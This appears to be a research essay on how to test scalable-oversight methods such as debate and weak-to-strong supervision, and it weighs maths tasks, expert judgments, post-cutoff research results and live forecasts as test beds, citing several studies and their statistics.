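Success on tasks with a hidden checker is weak evidence about tasks that have none. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to domains without verifiable truth the most critical question their debate results leave open. They expect that it may be much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no crisp deduction to check. Transfer isn't guaranteed even between tasks with ground truth, since the best method from Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study recovered only half as large a share of the performance gap on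 code as on chat.

Failing a maths test seems more informative than passing one. If debate can't help a judge find errors in maths, it is hard to see why it would help with a research plan. For an invented example where this reasoning works, suppose a method has a 50% chance of being useful on the real task. A useful method would pass the maths test 90% of the time, and a useless one would pass 60% of the time because maths is easier. A pass then raises the chance that the method is useful only to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

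This asymmetry depends on useful methods rarely failing. Suppose the experimenter has also taken away the supervisor's tools, so that a useful method passes only 50% of the time and a useless one 30%. If a method starts with a 50% chance of being useful, a failure lowers that chance to about 42% and a pass raises it to about 63%, so a failure is now less informative than a pass.

#### Failures that may not carry over

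In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Flawed reasoning can end in a correct answer, so a judge that found a flaw still had to work out the answer for itself. A person reviewing a proof or a safety argument could send it back after finding one serious flaw. So debate might do worse in this experiment than in such a review.

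The strength of the judge can also affect whether part of a method seems to work. Kenton and colleagues let the student reply to the critic and found no benefit with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, the reply did help. The student became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

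An AI judge may also fail where a person would not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, people's accuracy went from 51% to 49%. AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

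The human result is less clear than the title suggests. Each question had two options, so people who began at 41% accuracy would have risen to about 50% by guessing again at random. The percentages imply about 92 participants in this condition, which puts 57.6% only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The models also began with much higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, starting accuracy fell to near 50%, and debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points. Still, the study is a reason not to reject a method for human overseers just because it failed with one AI judge.

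When a method fails, a researcher can repeat the experiment without the restrictions on the supervisor, letting it run code, reason at length and reject an answer for a single flaw. If the method still fails, the failure is probably evidence about harder tasks. If it succeeds, the original failure may only mean that the supervisor was too weak.

### What could take the place of maths and code?

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of substitute task that are closer to fuzzy research work but still have known answers: questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, and research completed after the model's training cutoff. Forecasts of real events are a third option, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the supervisor gives a judgment.

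#### Questions for experts

Expert questions can cover the open-ended work that people want to delegate, and they don't need a short final answer that a checker could match. The supervisor's disadvantage is also realistic, since a layperson lacks the expert's knowledge.

The main loss is certainty. In a test for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, where coin flips would agree 50% of the time. If each pair has one better report and each person is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

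$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.58$$

which gives $p = 0.7$. A majority vote of five such people would be right about 84% of the time. With 16% of labels wrong at random, a true gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling would shrink to about 13.5. The test had only ten pairs, so the 58% is itself rough, and experts who share a misconception would do worse than this calculation suggests.

Expert judgments also take a lot of work to collect. A thousand items with five votes each would take 5,000 judgments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) collected 117 rankings from 20 people, most or all of whom had done or were doing a PhD. For each ranking, an expert read a paper and compared three or six attempts to reproduce one of its figures, including the code. The experts could see the original figure, which would make their labels more reliable than labels made without it.

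Even perfect agreement would not make the experiment fully realistic. A task that experts can judge reliably is hard to supervise only for non-experts, so the experiment can't include mistakes that experts would miss, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

#### Research finished after the cutoff

Completed research can supply a known answer that experts could not have predicted. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and tested whether a language model could predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. At least one idea in each pair was newer than the model's stated cutoff. On 45 of the harder pairs, a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on older results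 was right on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs.

This is a good example of human judgment failing on a question with a known answer. But the failure may be too complete for a weak-to-strong experiment, since the student can't learn anything from labels at chance level. The experiment would need questions on which the supervisor does a little better than chance.

The known answer also covers only which idea won on the chosen benchmarks, while a research manager would want to know whether the idea was worth pursuing and what the result meant. Extracting the answer can also introduce errors. The researchers used a language model to extract answers from the papers, and human checkers found that 11% of the sampled labels were wrong in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth.

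Running new experiments avoids the dependence on published papers. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and measured how each change affected the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and Kimi K3 did so for 69%. Because of that difference, a supervision experiment could use Kimi K3 as the supervisor and Opus 5.5 as the student. The measured result also depended fairly little on which model programmed the idea. When two models separately programmed the same 66 ideas, their versions scored nearly the same for 58 of them.

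But getting these answers takes far more computation than getting an answer matcher's. The roughly 2,600 experiments behind *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) took over 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 65 hours each. Small experiments like those of Bansal and colleagues need less, but they are less like large research projects.

Using old results instead brings back the problem of contamination. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing of later events. They got a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 to describe a meeting of the US and Chinese presidents in November 2023, although it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. They consider it safe to use only results from after a model's release date.

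Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a common test for this kind of leakage, comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on events after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the earlier ones. A model knows more about the world near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even if it has memorized nothing. To separate this effect from leakage, an experimenter needs outside information, such as a comparable model known to have no leakage.

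#### Forecasts that later resolve

No one can memorize or look up the answer to a live forecast. Forecasts could also let experimenters study supervision of a student that no available expert clearly outperforms. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as people with outstanding forecasting records.

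Testing on forecasting questions takes time and yields a small sample. In the spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, bots forecast 297 scored questions, which took until May to resolve. Direct comparisons with people can use even fewer questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions a Metaculus series with only 48 questions for this purpose, and criticizes some forecasting questions, such as those about podcast rankings, for having no policy or economic relevance.

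Each outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the supervisor says 60%, and the student says 70%. The standard Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The student's score is better than the supervisor's by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. On average the student gains 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average gain would reach two standard errors after around 340 independent questions of this kind, more than the whole spring tournament had.

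Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events as if they were still in the future, but the choice of questions can then reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. The experimenter already has an answer, and it must be no because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search results can also reveal what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology was prominent, although it became widely known only during the pandemic.

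Bowkis and colleagues propose asking a model for forecasts about groups of related events, to see whether it accounts for the connections between them. Ordinary maths problems don't test this. A supervisor who treats ten related events as independent would be as overconfident as one who treats ten studies with a shared assumption as independent, but with forecasts, researchers would eventually be able to detect the overconfidence by comparing the predictions with what happened.
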